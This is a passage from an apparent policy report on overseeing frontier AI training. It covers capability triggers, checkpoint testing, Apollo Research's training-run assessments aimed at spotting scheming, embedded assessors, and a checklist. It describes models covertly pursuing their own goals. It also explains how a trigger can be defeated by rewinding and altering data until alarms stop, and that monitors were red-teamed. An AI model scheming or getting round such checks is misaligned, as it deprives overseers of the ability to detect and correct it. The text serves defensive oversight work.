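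The only direct way for outsiders to find misses is to test checkpoints saved while the trigger was not firing. Suppose the trigger did not fire for 90 days and the developer saved one checkpoint a day. The outsider should evaluate the last checkpoint first. If it lacks the capability, the earlier ones probably do too. If it has the capability, the trigger missed it, and a binary search with about seven short tests would show roughly when the capability appeared. Those tests would cost about $25,000 at $3,550 each, plus $1m in total for full evaluations of the checkpoints just before and after the capability apparently emerged.

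The outside evaluator should also test a few randomly chosen earlier checkpoints, in case later training suppressed the ability. The developer has to guard these stored checkpoints as carefully as the current model, because either would be worth stealing.

Apollo Research, a safety lab, argues for a broader practice that it calls training-run assessments, in which a third party examines how a model developed during post-training. Apollo Research is mainly concerned with scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues its own goals. It thinks that signs of scheming may be visible midway through training and much harder to find in the finished model, and gives this slightly better than even odds. It describes three kinds of access:

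- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The developer runs the outsider's tests on intermediate checkpoints, or lets the outsider query them directly.
- **Data inspections.** The outsider examines training data, RL tasks and the model's attempts at them.
- **Process reviews.** The developer records each decision it took during the run and what prompted it.

The first and last of these matter most for a trigger. The outsider could replay the signal on the checkpoints, rerun the short test, and compare the results with the log. Process reviews also address a subtle way to defeat a trigger. If the team goes back to an earlier checkpoint and changes the data every time the alarm sounds, it will eventually get a run in which the alarm doesn't sound, whether or not the model still has the capability. This can happen even if each change is reasonable. The log should therefore include abandoned branches and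 every change that followed an alarm.

The main objection is that this exposes some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that fit in a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Nobody can make an assessor forget an algorithm, so contracts are the main protection for ideas. Outsiders also need access to learn how to assess runs, but developers hesitate to give it to people without experience. Apollo suggests starting with old runs or the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. The work can go on alongside training, so it needn't delay a release.

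Embedded assessors work inside the company with wider access, roughly that of an employee, so they could watch an alarm as it happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

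Both companies have since committed to embedded assessments, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with the assessors. According to Johnson, the assessors include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site assessors will see more secrets than remote assessors, sometimes by accident, and that companies may fear embarrassing or legally awkward findings. They suggest supervision, separate work areas, and a period during which departing assessors can't join a competitor. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable conclusions, and the assessors would say whether the cuts mattered. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body.

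The assessor should receive every trigger alarm and waiver at the same time as the company's own staff. A quarterly report is too slow if the lead time is a week. The public version can omit the exact thresholds, since publishing them might help someone tune a run to stay just below them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a confidential annex for regulators to protect details about insider threats, and such an annex would suit thresholds too.

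### Checklist

1. Before the run, fix the signal, threshold, short test and definition of a crossing, and give an outside body a hash of the file.
2. Name the people who can order or waive each step, and keep waivers out of the training team's hands.
3. Have safeguards and evaluators ready to start on the day of an alarm.
4. Read the signal every six hours on every branch, and treat a day without readings as an alarm.
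5. After an alarm, restrict access to the checkpoints and run the short test daily.
6. Give the full evaluation to the first checkpoint that tests positive, or to the latest one when the forecast window closes.
7. Run the backstop on its date, however quiet the signal has been.
8. Log every alarm, waiver, abandoned branch and change of data, and share the log with the outside assessor as it grows.
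9. After the run, evaluate the last checkpoint of each silent period and a few earlier ones chosen at random.
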